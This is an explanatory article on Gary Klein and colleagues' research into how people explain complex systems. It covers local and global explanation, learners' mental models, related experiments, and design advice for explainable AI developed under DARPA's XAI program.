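# Gary Klein's model of how people explain complex systems to others

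## What did Klein and his colleagues study?

Gary Klein's model of explaining describes how people help others understand a complicated device or system. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) based the model on 73 cases of explaining. It combines a model of local explaining, which covers why a device did one particular, usually surprising thing, with a model of global explaining, which covers how a device works in general. The cases also led the team to reject several common beliefs about how explaining happens.

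In their papers, Klein and his colleagues call the person who gives an explanation the explainer and the person trying to understand the learner. A good explanation improves the learner's mental model, meaning the learner's beliefs about how something works, where it fails and what to do then. A driver who uses cruise control has a mental model of it, perhaps a rough one, which may contain errors that do no harm until the car reaches a steep hill.

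Klein is a psychologist who came to this subject from naturalistic decision making, a research tradition that studies how people think and decide in real work instead of in laboratory tasks. The tradition took its name from a 1989 workshop of about 30 researchers, according to *Macrocognition* (2016), a short history with Klein as its lead author. By then Klein had already studied firefighters. Under time pressure, they could decide without comparing options, by recognising a familiar kind of situation and acting on the pattern. That account fitted 80 to 90 percent of their decisions. Klein argues that laboratory research could not have discovered this, because the skill takes 10 to 20 years to develop and experiments at the time gave college students unfamiliar tasks.

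Researchers in the tradition went on to study planning and sensemaking (trying to work out what is going on in a confusing situation) in much the same way, by observing people doing it and then building a model of what they saw. The 2021 study uses this approach to study explaining. It appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which belongs to a professional group that grew out of the same community, so the journal's readers probably already accepted cases as evidence.

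### A psychology team among engineers

Work on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) prompted the study. XAI is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year XAI program. Systems that learn from data were performing very well, but the best performers were often the hardest to understand. The users DARPA had in mind included an intelligence analyst whose software recommends some activity for further investigation, and an operator who has to decide whether to trust an autonomous vehicle with the next mission.

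The agency wanted systems that could do more than give reasons for single decisions. Under the definition in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), an explainable system can also describe its own strengths and weaknesses and convey how it will behave in future. Eleven teams set out to build such systems. Five worked on data analytics, such as software that picks out events of interest in large collections of video, three worked on autonomous systems, and three worked on both.

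Klein's team was the twelfth, and it studied the psychology of explanation. It brought together the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Michigan Technological University and Klein's company, MacroCognition. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists its core members as himself, Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, and says their job was to formulate psychological models of explanation and present them to AI researchers. The team also helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, work out how to measure whether an explanation had helped a user.

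DARPA originally planned a task that Gunning (2016) described as "primarily theoretical" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders. The psychologists would summarise existing theories of explanation, deliver a final report on them after twelve months, and then turn the theory into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. Gunning did not ask for new observations of people explaining things.

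### Why the team went looking for cases

Klein's team began with a literature review. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) covers philosophy, several branches of psychology, research on teamwork and some forty years of earlier attempts to make computers explain themselves. Philosophers of science had analysed explanation as a kind of deduction, as an account of causal mechanisms and as statistical inference, but they were mostly concerned with explanation in science, and the review cites an earlier judgment that such accounts don't work for explanation in general. Psychologists had studied mental models extensively, though much of their research concerned teaching in schools. This left a gap in research on how someone who knows a machine explains it to someone who is baffled by it.

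The other reason was the way engineers built explainable systems. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), they typically began at the time with an assertion about what makes an explanation good, such as that it should be simple, and then built software that put it into practice. They often tested neither the assertion nor the software on users. If nobody has checked what a good explanation looks like, it makes sense to start by studying people who already explain complicated things to each other.

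Hoffman, Klein and Mueller (2018), in *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*, present the reading as preparation for empirical work, including the analysis of a collection of cases of what they call "naturalistic explanation". The computational model still appears beside the work on modelling explanation in XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*, a catalogue of what the team delivered to the program.

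While the team was still collecting cases, Gunning and Aha reported that it was asking what must happen for a person to be satisfied with an attempt to explain how a complex system works, or why it acted as it did in a given situation. The two halves of that question match the team's two eventual models, of global and local explaining. The distinction did not originate with the cases, since AI researchers had also been separating "how does it work" from "why did it do that" for decades, and Mueller and Veinott's paper cites a 1992 article on expert systems for it. But the team could use the cases to learn in detail how each kind of explaining works and to check whether real explainers keep the two apart.

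### The 73 cases

The study was archival, meaning that the researchers used existing records rather than staging explanations. According to the abstract, the team examined 73 cases and was particularly interested in those about the workings of complex systems or technologies, which implies that some cases were about other things. In 2018 the team had described the collection more narrowly, as explanations of computational systems, so its scope seems to have widened. It would be a mistake to read the study as 73 observations of people explaining AI.

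Gunning and Aha describe cases in which individuals "create or receive" explanations, which suggests that the team was interested in both giving and receiving them. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) call the 73 cases a large corpus and emphasize receiving explanations. That is many cases for this kind of work, though very few for a survey. A companion study of how people judge whether a story is plausible, *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, based its model on 23 cases.

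Two findings about the cases recur in the later papers. First, people explaining how a system works (a global explanation) usually give examples of particular things it did, and people explaining one event (a local explanation) usually reveal something about how the system works in general. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* that the local-global distinction is convenient but does not describe actual explanations well. Second, learners make a deliberate effort of their own to understand the system, whatever material an explainer supplies. The team calls this effort self-explanation.

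### Explaining as something people do

Klein and his colleagues based their study on a definition of explaining as "taking the perspective and knowledge of the Learner into account" and then determining whether the learner is satisfied, rather than just offering a statement. Someone who correctly describes a gearbox to a person who has never heard of a gear has not explained it in this sense. Neither has someone who leaves without finding out whether the learner is satisfied.

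In the older view, the words themselves contain the explanation. The classic version is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 model, which treats a scientific explanation as a deduction of the event from general laws and a description of the circumstances. Whether the deduction succeeds does not depend on who is listening. Few people still defend this as a theory of everyday explanation, as Timothy Miller notes in his review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). But people continued to treat an explanation as a finished object, which comes naturally to engineers, since software can produce such an object.

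Early in the DARPA program, Klein's own team used a simple model of this sort to show developers what to measure: the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and the user's performance improves. They later nicknamed this the "spoon feeding" model. It puts everything the learner does into the third step, without describing how the learner comes to understand.

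In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues argue that an explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that what counts as one depends on what the learner needs, already knows and is trying to do. They therefore offer two ways to judge an explanation. Independent judges can use a checklist to rate a text for qualities such as clarity and precision, without involving users. Users can rate on a separate scale how well they feel they understand a system after working with it. An explanation that passes the checklist can still leave users dissatisfied.

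The definition has precedents. Linguists had long pointed out that speakers rely on what they share with their listeners, and that explaining something to people who already understand it can wrongly imply that they don't. Other writers had treated explanation as a dialogue, or as a problem that two parties solve together. Klein and his colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and claim only that the activity of explaining had received less attention than the statements that make up an explanation.

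The second half of the definition is a problem because it relies on the learner's satisfaction. Satisfied learners feel that they understand, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Mueller and Veinott themselves cite the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and warn that more explanatory material may raise a user's trust without raising understanding. An explainer who stops when the learner looks content may therefore stop too early. The definition describes when explainers think they have finished, which is reasonable for a study of explainers, but meeting it does not guarantee that the learner's mental model has improved.

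### What a collection of cases can establish

Records of people explaining things are good evidence of what explainers do and in what order. With enough records, a researcher can see which steps recur and draw a model of the sequence. A few clear counterexamples are also enough to refute a general claim. For example, a handful of explanations that combine a system's general workings with its particular actions would refute the claim that people only ever use one or the other.

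The 73 cases are not a random sample of explanations, so if half the explainers in them had used an analogy, it would not follow that half of all explainers do. The team was especially interested in complex technology, so the proportions partly reflect what the researchers were looking for. The archive may also be biased, since people tend to record an explanation when something about it strikes them as worth recording.

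The cases also cannot show that a particular way of explaining causes learning. That requires a comparison like the one the DARPA program planned for testing its AI systems. Gunning and Aha list four conditions: users perform a task with a system that gives no explanations, with the same system explaining every decision, with the same system giving only partial explanations, and with a standard system that cannot explain its decisions. If users do better when the system explains every decision than when it explains nothing, the explanations are the likely reason. An archive of cases has no comparison group, so a learner who ended up understanding might have done so anyway, by tinkering with the device or asking someone else.

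Klein and his colleagues conclude that the cases revealed mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and about what makes "an explanation that encourages learning". Cases can reveal the first kind of mistake, but the second part of the conclusion is at least partly a claim about cause and effect, which 73 cases can make plausible but not establish.

Researchers in Klein's tradition faced this complaint in 2001, when they set out their approach in a decision-making journal. The journal printed 16 commentaries, which centred on the demand for more rigorous and controlled methods. *Macrocognition* concedes much of this criticism ("Guilty as charged"), saying that this kind of research is concerned less with testing hypotheses than with formulating useful models, and less with precision than with plausibility. It argues that science begins with observing the thing one wants to understand,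 and that studies of people at work offer unique opportunities for discovery. The firefighter research supports that defence. Other teams found the same pattern of decision making among military leaders and managers of offshore oil platforms, and later studies tested the model and supported it.

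## How does explaining a surprising event differ from explaining a whole system?

Local explaining ("why did it do that?") and global explaining ("how does it work?") have different triggers and meet different learner needs. It is usually easier to tell when a local explanation has succeeded.

Local explaining starts when a device does something the learner did not expect, so the learner must already have had some mental model of it, however rough. The learner wants to know why this happened instead of what they expected. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, argue that explaining why something is as it is also involves explaining why it is not otherwise. They add that such contrasts may only help users who already have a model of typical behaviour. People who are surprised usually have one, though it may be wrong.

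Global explaining can start without any particular event. Someone may get a new tool, have to train others to use it, or need to decide how far to rely on it. That person may have few expectations to correct and much to learn, including where the system fails. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues say that trainers need to know how an AI system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They also say that some users do not care how a system works and just want to get on with the job.

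In both cases, Klein and colleagues judge when to stop explaining by whether the learner is satisfied. This test is probably easier to apply after a surprise, because the original question is answered once the learner can fit the odd event into their picture of the device. Someone who asks how a whole system works can always ask about one more condition, so a sensible stopping point depends on the tasks they have to do with the system. A global explanation can also go out of date. If an AI system keeps learning from new data, its users may need a new explanation, although Hoffman, Miller and colleagues see little reason to repeat one when nothing important has changed.

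The distinction goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. Their developers found that users needed both "architectural" explanations of how the program worked and "procedural" explanations of why it had done something. In their 2019 literature review, Mueller and colleagues describe the explainable systems of that period as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. This was feasible because people had written the rules. Developers of systems that learn from data have no such rules to translate, and Mueller and colleagues note in their paper on design principles that most of these developers' recent work has concerned local explanations.

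### What makes someone want an explanation

A trigger is an event or question that makes someone want an explanation. Surprise is only one kind. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues list fourteen questions that can act as triggers, and for each they give what the user needs to understand and what the user is trying to accomplish. Five of them show the range:

| The user's question | What the user wants to understand | What the user wants to achieve |
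|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | How to operate the system | Getting the main task done |
| How does it work? | The mechanism, in terms the user can follow | A feeling that the answer was satisfying |
| What did it just do? | The mechanism, in terms the user can follow | A feeling that the answer was sufficient |
| Why didn't it do something else? | What to expect, and why the result was a surprise | Satisfying curiosity and deciding how far to trust and rely on the system |
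| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | What to expect | Staying in control |

Someone who asks how to use a system wants to start work, so explaining its mechanism would be the wrong answer. The questions "how does it work?" and "what did it just do?" both concern the mechanism, but their goals differ slightly. A person who asks about a single event may want to know enough to carry on, while a person who asks about the whole system may want to feel that they understand it.

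Users who ask what to do when the system gets it wrong are asking about events that have not happened yet, and they want a plan more than a reason. Their question does not fit neatly under either local or global explanation, so that distinction covers only some of what people ask about a machine.

The list comes from research on XAI systems, with some support from interviews about what people need explained. It did not come from the 73 cases, and it doesn't show how often people ask each question. It does count against the early XAI developers' frequent practice of permanently displaying "reasons" for every decision. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues think explanations are most needed when something has triggered the need, though they say it is unclear whether a permanent display makes users perform worse.

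### A car that brakes for no visible reason

An invented example shows both kinds of explaining. A driver is on a motorway on a sunny evening, with nothing on the road, when the car's driver-assistance system brakes hard for a second and then releases the brakes. Later the driver asks a friend, an engineer who worked on the system, why it braked.

The friend says that the road dipped just before a steel bridge, so for a moment the bridge was straight ahead of the car's radar, where a stopped lorry would be. Normally the camera would have shown that the lane was clear, but the low sun was dazzling it. The driver objects that the car had gone under another bridge ten minutes earlier without braking. The friend replies that the road was level there, so the radar beam passed underneath. That makes sense to the driver, so the friend can stop explaining.

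Suppose the driver had instead asked, on the day they bought the car, how the braking system works. The friend would have said that the radar measures an object's distance and how fast the car is closing on it, that the camera helps to identify the object, and that the computer sounds a warning and then brakes if a crash seems likely. A useful answer would also cover when the system can fail, such as when the sun dazzles the camera, and what to do then, such as pressing the accelerator to override the brakes. The driver might then ask about snow, cyclists and trailers, and the friend would have to judge when the driver knew enough for their own journeys.

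Like the explainers in the 73 cases, the friend mixes the two kinds. The answer about one evening includes the general fact that the radar can mistake a bridge for an obstacle where the road dips. Without it, the driver might know why the car braked at that bridge and still be surprised at the next one. The general account also uses particular situations, because "the camera can fail" means little without an example such as a low sun. Mueller and colleagues likewise say that people often come to understand a complex system through a mixture of global and local material. The two kinds of explaining therefore differ more in the question that starts them than in what the explainer says.

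### Choosing which causes to mention

The friend mentioned the dip, the bridge and the sun, but there were other causes. The radar measures height poorly. The manufacturer chose to let the car brake even when the camera can't confirm an obstacle. The driver, let us say, had also set the system to its most sensitive level. Anyone who explains a single event has to choose among causes like these, and a complete list would be little help to the driver.

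Klein proposed what he calls a causal landscape while discussing Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire*, as van Gelder (2015) describes in *causal storyboards help illuminate causal complexity*. Snook had tried to trace everything that led two US fighter jets to shoot down two US Army helicopters in 1994, and produced a diagram of dozens of interconnected factors. Klein suggests rating each factor in such a diagram by how much impact it had and how easily someone could have negated it or could do so in future. The explainer keeps the whole diagram in view but picks out the few causes that matter most. Klein writes, "Without reducing some of the complexity we'd be confused about how to act."

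In the braking example, the bridge and the dip had a large impact, but nobody is going to rebuild the road. The sensitivity setting may have mattered less, but the driver can change it in a few seconds, so the friend should probably have mentioned it. For an engineer at the manufacturer, the more useful cause is the decision to brake without confirmation from the camera. Van Gelder, drawing on work by Runde and de Rond, notes that the right cause to cite depends on who is explaining, to whom and for what purpose.

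Klein's second criterion makes explanations more useful, but it can also distort them, because the cause that is easiest to change is not always the one most responsible. A driver who hears only about the sensitivity setting may conclude that the braking was their own fault, which might suit the manufacturer. Van Gelder makes the same point about lung cancer in smokers, which people may attribute to tobacco companies, cigarette smoke or the smokers' own choices, depending on their agenda.

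### Comparing the two kinds in an experiment

If real explanations usually mix the two kinds, the difference may not matter to the person receiving them. Mueller and colleagues found little research comparing the benefits of each. One exception is Alam's (2020) master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, *Investigating the Impact of Explanation on Repairing Trust in AI Diagnostic Systems*. Mueller supervised it and Hoffman was on the committee, so it is not an independent check on the ideas of Klein and his colleagues.

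Alam first interviewed physicians, who reported using both kinds of explanation. Sometimes they explained how a disease or the process of diagnosis works, and sometimes justified a particular diagnosis from the patient's symptoms and test results. Two experiments followed, which Alam and Mueller (2021) published as *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*.

In the first, 80 undergraduates played a patient with stomach trouble who consults MediBot, a simulated AI system, over six imaginary weeks. The session took about 20 minutes, with crosswords separating the weeks. MediBot first made a reasonable but wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. The patient improved and then got worse, and after further tests MediBot changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

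One group received no explanations. The global group began with a tutorial on how MediBot makes diagnoses, which included a warning that MediBot starts with the most likely condition and so can be wrong in particular cases. Each week, the local group received a chart of each disease's probability and a written explanation of the current decision. After each week, all the students rated MediBot's explanations on six scales, including satisfaction and trust. At the end, they rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with four statements about their understanding of the system.

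The local group gave higher weekly ratings, especially around the change of diagnosis. Averaged over all six weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, so the benefit depended on timing. The global group's weekly ratings were no higher than those of students who got no explanation, even though the tutorial had warned the global group about this kind of error.

The final ratings of understanding are harder to interpret. On two statements, one about MediBot's method of systematic elimination and one about why it changed its mind, the global group scored about 0.6 points higher than the group without explanations, and the local group scored about 0.5 and 0.7 points higher, respectively. Alam and Mueller write that the global group did significantly better than the local group on two of the four statements, but the pairwise tests they report show no significant difference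 between those groups on any of them. Mueller and colleagues summarise the result by saying that local explanations improved immediate satisfaction and global ones affected final judgments of understanding. On these numbers, however, local explanations helped both during the scenario and at the end, while the global tutorial helped only at the end.

This may be because the local and global explanations overlapped. The global tutorial included two example cases, one where MediBot's first diagnosis was right and one where it was wrong. Students in the local group could see one disease become less likely and another more likely from week to week, which is a good way to learn that a system works by elimination.

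The design also makes it hard to attribute the weekly result to the kind of explanation alone. The local group got a new explanation with a chart every week, while the global group got one tutorial and then had to keep rating explanations it was no longer receiving. Alam also ran the global group after the other two, so students were not randomly assigned across all three groups, and the global group's sample was small. The final ratings record whether students felt they understood MediBot but don't test their actual understanding.

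The second experiment compared only local explanations. Alam and Mueller randomly assigned 113 other students to receive written reasons, written reasons with charts, written reasons with examples of similar past cases, or no explanation. On most measures, written reasons alone were no better than no explanation. Adding charts or examples raised satisfaction in the third and fourth weeks, when the diagnosis was failing, and neither addition was clearly better than the other. By the last two weeks, when MediBot had found the right diagnosis, all four groups were about equally satisfied. This fits the idea that people mainly want an explanation when something has gone wrong, though the participants were students pretending to be ill.

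## How does an explainer find out what the learner misunderstands?

Three drivers who ask why their car braked at the bridge might each have a different mistaken belief. The first thinks radar can measure an object's height, and the friend's account of the dip in the road corrects this. The second knows about the radar but thinks the camera always overrides it, and needs to hear about the low sun. The third thinks the driver can do nothing about the braking once it starts. An answer that covers the dip, the bridge and the sun helps the first two drivers but doesn't correct the third driver's belief, which is the most dangerous.

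Klein and colleagues make the learner's perspective and knowledge part of their definition of explaining. In their paper on design principles, Mueller and colleagues add that people who come to understand something have usually changed an earlier belief as well as learned something new. An explainer who knows the earlier belief is more likely to predict what will change it.

### Mistaken beliefs about explaining

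The main belief that Klein's team rejects is that an explanation is a message for the explainer to deliver, which was the idea behind the team's own early "spoon feeding" model. The design principles, which Klein co-wrote and published a few months before the study of the 73 cases, instead describe explaining as a process in which two people reach common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions.

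According to the principles, no single explanation suits everybody, and a first explanation is not enough without comparisons, practice or a chance to explore. People also may not understand a system even if they can see its inner workings. For example, someone can read every line of a program and still not know why it did what it did. Mueller and colleagues based these principles on about forty years of research and their own work, not on the 73 cases alone.

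Klein had criticized the message view long before he studied AI. In *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, a paper on training, Klein and Baxter (2006) call it the storehouse metaphor, in which an instructor works out what knowledge is missing, adds it, and tests whether the learner now knows it. They accept that this works for facts and simple procedures. The third driver, for example, mostly needs to be told that pressing the accelerator overrides the brakes. But they object to using this method when the learner's whole picture of how something works is wrong.

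### What to ask about

In 2006 Klein and Baxter defined a mental model as a cluster of causal beliefs about how things happen. Klein has since widened the definition. In a field study of eight panel operators, who control petrochemical plants, he, Joseph Borders and Ron Besuijen found that how the system works was only part of what the operators knew. *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, a post by Borders for ShadowBox, the training company Klein founded, lists four components of a mental model: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions.

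In a podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Gary Klein*, Klein describes the last component as being able to anticipate confusion among the people he will work with. An experienced operator's mental model of a plant would then include some idea of how a new colleague is likely to misunderstand it. Explainers need this knowledge, and someone can understand a machine very well without it.

Eight operators in one industry are a small basis for a general theory of mental models, but the matrix makes a handy checklist. For the driver, its four parts might suggest these questions:

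| Part of the mental model | A question for the driver | A mistake the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | How does the car know that something is in the way? | Thinking that the camera does everything |
| How it fails | When might it brake for no reason? | Expecting trouble only in snow or heavy rain |
| Workarounds | What would you do if it braked with a lorry close behind you? | Not knowing that the accelerator overrides the brakes |
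| Confusions | What might someone who borrowed the car get wrong? | Mixing up automatic braking and cruise control |

These questions ask the driver to predict or decide something, so they reveal more than "do you understand?" In their 2019 literature review, Mueller and colleagues also see promise in asking people to predict what an AI system will decide and then interviewing them. A correct prediction can be a lucky guess, and the interview helps show whether the person's reasoning was sound.

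### Letting the learner do the explaining

The explainer can also ask the learner to explain the system back. Learners already do some of this silently, through self-explanation. If the learner does it aloud, the explainer can hear how the learner has understood the explanation.

Explaining also helps the learner. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which people often learned a topic better by explaining it than by other methods, such as reading the material twice. In one experiment it describes, some people explained why items might belong to a category while others described the items carefully. Those who explained were more likely to discover the subtle rules that determined membership. Looking for a reason seems to lead people to find patterns that cover more than one case.

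Explaining also exposes gaps in understanding that learners did not know they had. The illusion of explanatory depth extends even to everyday things such as zips and toilets, though apparently not to simple facts such as the names of capital cities. One suggested reason is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Another is that they notice its visible parts and forget the hidden ones.

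In the first of three experiments by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people rated their understanding of six mechanical devices from 1 to 7. They then tried to explain one in as much detail as they could and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained, as in earlier research, and also for the other five. Ratings can drop simply because people give them a second time, so the later experiments added a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of others. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip then reported knowing less about how snow forms.

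A learner who says "yes, that makes sense" may be sincere and still have little idea how a device works. A learner's sudden feeling of ignorance is not a much better guide, because it spreads to subjects unrelated to the one they tried to explain. The explainer has to listen to the learner's own explanation and notice which step is missing or wrong.

### Why a wrong model can survive a good explanation

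Finding the mistake may not be enough to correct it. Klein and Baxter argue that people use their existing mental model to interpret whatever they hear, including evidence against that model. Students need a better model to understand the feedback that would show them what is wrong with their current one. So they may first have to lose confidence in the old model, a process Klein and Baxter call unlearning.

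Knowledge shields are arguments people use to explain away evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs. The term comes from research on paediatric cardiologists. For example, the driver who thinks the camera always overrules the radar could hear about the low sun and decide that this particular camera must be faulty. Klein and Baxter expect experts to be especially good at this, because their more sophisticated mental models give them more ways to dismiss an anomaly. They predict that people with a little skill may sometimes be easier to teach than people with more skill, who have more to unlearn.

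They give two examples of training that works this way. Lia DiBello and her colleagues ran a two-day programme for managers that began with a simulation of their own business, designed to make them fail in the same way they were failing in real life. On the second day the managers tried again, more willing to think about the work differently. John Schmitt's pencil-and-paper exercises for the US Marine Corps put Marines in situations that shook their confidence in their ideas about tactics. The friend could do something similar on a small scale by asking the second driver what the car should do at the bridge if the camera's input always takes priority. The driver would have to answer that the car should not brake, although it actually did brake there.

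Unlearning is plausible, but Klein and Baxter offer little evidence for it. They say they know of no explicit research on unlearning in individuals, and they don't compare either programme with ordinary training. The theory also predicts that each person's understanding improves in jumps, which disappear when researchers average many people's learning curves, but Klein and Baxter don't test this.

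Klein and Baxter compare learners to a snake shedding its skin, as if one complete model replaced another, but they also say that people usually put a mental model together on the spot from fragments and partial beliefs. If so, the explainer may not find a single settled misunderstanding to remove. The driver might give one account of the brakes when asked about bridges and a different one when asked about cyclists, so it helps to ask about more than one situation. Complete beginners may have no model to unlearn and need help forming a first one.

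### A formal model of the explainer's guess

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a similar idea in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*. In their example, Alice is leading her friend Bob somewhere when he asks, "Wait, why are we going this way?" Alice first infers what Bob believes and then chooses what to tell him.

The explainer starts with some idea of how probable each of Bob's possible mental models is, and updates it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. His question makes it more likely that he has a mental model in which this turn is surprising. If he would have found an earlier turn surprising under some model, he would probably have asked about it, so his silence then makes that model less likely.

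Alice then gives each possible explanation, *u*, a value:

V(u) = E[ p(e₀ | r(m, u)) + γ p(e₁ | r(m, u)) + γ² p(e₂ | r(m, u)) + … ]

Here *m* is Bob's present mental model and *r(m, u)* is his model after he hears the explanation. Bob asked about event *e₀*, and *e₁*, *e₂* and so on are the events that follow. Each *p* is the probability of an event under Bob's revised model, so it is high when the event no longer surprises him. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later events count for less. Since Alice isn't sure what Bob believes, *E* is the average over his possible mental models, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. An explanation is therefore valuable if it helps Bob understand what just happened and keeps him from being surprised by what comes next.

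Alice subtracts a penalty from this value. The penalty rises with the length of the explanation and with the number of things in it that Bob already knows. The second part is a social penalty, because telling people what they already know can sound condescending. The higher the result, the more likely she is to choose that explanation.

Chandra and colleagues describe Alice as maximising Bob's future utility, but the formula only rewards her for reducing his surprise and does not measure whether he makes better decisions. By this formula, a driver who expects every false alarm but doesn't know how to override the brakes would count as well informed.

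To test the model, the researchers invented a small town with two convenience stores, a bank and a cash machine. Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, but a parade may have closed the main street, one store may be shut, the bank workers may be on strike, or Alice may need cash. The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each person nine of 15 scenarios. Participants chose which of four true statements Alice should use to answer Bob's question, and could choose none. In one scenario, Alice needs cash and the bank is closed, which fully explains the turn Bob asks about, but participants also had her mention the closed street, apparently because Bob would otherwise be puzzled on the way back.

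The model accounted for 88 percent of the variation in how often people chose each statement. Chandra and colleagues then removed parts of it to find out which ones mattered. The figure fell to 81 percent when Alice ignored Bob's future surprise, and to 51 percent when she faced no social penalty for telling him things he knew. It was still 86 percent when she assumed Bob knew of nothing unusual instead of making inferences about him.

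The last result bears directly on Klein's claim, because people in this experiment hardly needed to diagnose a particular listener. They could do nearly as well by imagining an uninformed one. That may be because the town was so simple that the uninformed listener was usually a good guess. It would be a worse guess for a driver with years of experience and one odd belief about cameras. The researchers also adjusted the model's settings to fit the same answers they used to judge it, which makes all the versions look better than they should.

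Bob also believes whatever Alice tells him and revises his mental model to match, without the resistance that Klein and Baxter describe. Because the participants chose explanations for an imaginary Bob, the experiment measured what people think a good explanation is but did not test whether it would improve a listener's understanding.

### What explainers do in practice

In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024), Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues studied nine students who learned the strategy board game Quarto and each explained it to someone else without the game in front of them. They interviewed the explainers before and after the conversation. They also showed them moments from a video of it and asked what the listener had known or needed at that point.

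The explainers kept track of their listeners. Before they met, they mostly guessed from their own knowledge of games. Early in the conversation they relied partly on what they had already covered, and later more on the listener's questions, comments and summaries. One listener asked whether players choose a piece for themselves or for their opponent, and from this the explainer learned exactly which rule was still unclear. The explainers' first guesses about what listeners wanted were more about strategy, winning and socialising than about pieces and rules, but most of the interests they later recalled listeners expressing concerned pieces and rules.

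Much of this was tracking what the listener had not yet learned, which is easier than finding out what the listener misunderstands. The interviewers encouraged this by asking what the listener did not know yet. Their questions may also have prompted explainers to form opinions they hadn't held during the explanation. Schaffer and colleagues report what explainers believed about their listeners but do not compare those beliefs with a test of what the listeners knew, so a confident explainer could have been mistaken.

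Klein's advice to start from the learner's beliefs is therefore better supported as a guide for explainers than as a description of what most people do. We can't tell from nine students explaining a board game how common it is for explainers to really diagnose misunderstandings, and professional tutors may be better at it. But the students often stopped explaining while they still thought the listener had gaps. Their reasons were sensible. Some gaps didn't matter for playing, and others, such as how to act on a strategy in a particular position, were hard to fill by talking, so the listener would have to play the game.

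## What does this research recommend for AI explanations, and has it been tested?

The DARPA program began with a "spoon feeding" model of explainable AI, in which the system delivers an explanation and the user understands it. This model left out learning by experimenting. Klein's team replaced it with a loop in which the user tries the system, forms an idea of how it works, explores whatever explanations are available, and revises the idea when something doesn't fit. The user then works with a somewhat better mental model until the next surprise, when the process repeats. Mueller and colleagues therefore advise developers to supply material that helps users explain the system to themselves.

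The two pictures lead to different designs. For the car that braked at the bridge, a developer working from the first picture might display "obstacle ahead" whenever the car brakes, and then ask drivers whether the message was clear. A developer working from the second might let the driver replay the event and see what the car would have done if the sun had been higher. If the first picture is right, a good explanation should help almost anyone who reads it, but if the second is right, whether it helps may depend on what the user has to do with it.

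### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

Klein's team drew up the Self-Explanation Scorecard to help developers judge how well a system supports users' own efforts to understand it. The version that Mueller and colleagues describe has eight levels. The braking car shows what each might look like:

| Level | What the system provides | What the driver might get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | Nothing, so the driver has to guess |
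| 2. Features | The parts of the input that the system used | A camera image with the bridge outlined |
| 3. Successes | Examples of good decisions | Clips of the car braking for stopped lorries |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general account of how the system works | A page about the radar, camera and computer |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind a decision | The rule for when a radar signal is enough to apply the brakes |
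| 6. Failures | Examples of mistakes | Clips of the car braking for bridges |
| 7. Comparisons | Similar cases, or what would have happened if something had changed | The same bridge at noon, when the car drove on, and at sunset, when it braked |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for mistakes, or a way for users to work them out | An account of the dip and the low sun, or a simulator in which the driver can change both |

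The outlined bridge is little help to the driver by itself, but combined with clips of successes and failures, it helps the driver work out that the car sometimes mistakes a bridge for an obstacle.

Mueller and colleagues caution that a higher level is not necessarily more effective in a particular case. The levels roughly follow the complexity of the reasoning they support, and the team only supposes that higher ones generally give users more relevant information. For example, a driver who doesn't know that the accelerator overrides the brakes needs one sentence from the manual, and might not learn this from a level 8 simulator.

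In the 2023 version, Hoffman and colleagues dropped the level for mechanisms, moved failures below AI reasoning, and added two levels at the top. At one, users can explore by changing the input and watching the result, and at the other they can also give feedback that improves the system and its explanations. The researchers used this version to score 34 explainable systems from published papers. At least nine got no further than surface features, but at least ten reached the exploration level.

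The levels are evidently hard to tell apart, since two raters at first agreed on only about half of the systems, and the team refined the definitions as it went. The scores also describe what a system offers, so a system can score well even if no one has learned anything from it.

### Advice that follows from how people explain

Mueller and colleagues list fourteen design principles. Many, such as involving users early, would apply to any software, but four pieces of their advice follow more directly from the study of explaining.

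One recommendation is to make explanations interactive. A person can answer a follow-up question or try another example, while much explainable software produces only a single output.

They also recommend contrasting examples that differ in only one way, which works like a small experiment. A driver can learn something about the camera from two clips of the same bridge that differ only in the height of the sun, whereas two clips from different roads in different weather could suggest almost any cause. Developers should therefore decide what users need to learn before choosing examples, since examples picked at random may not help.

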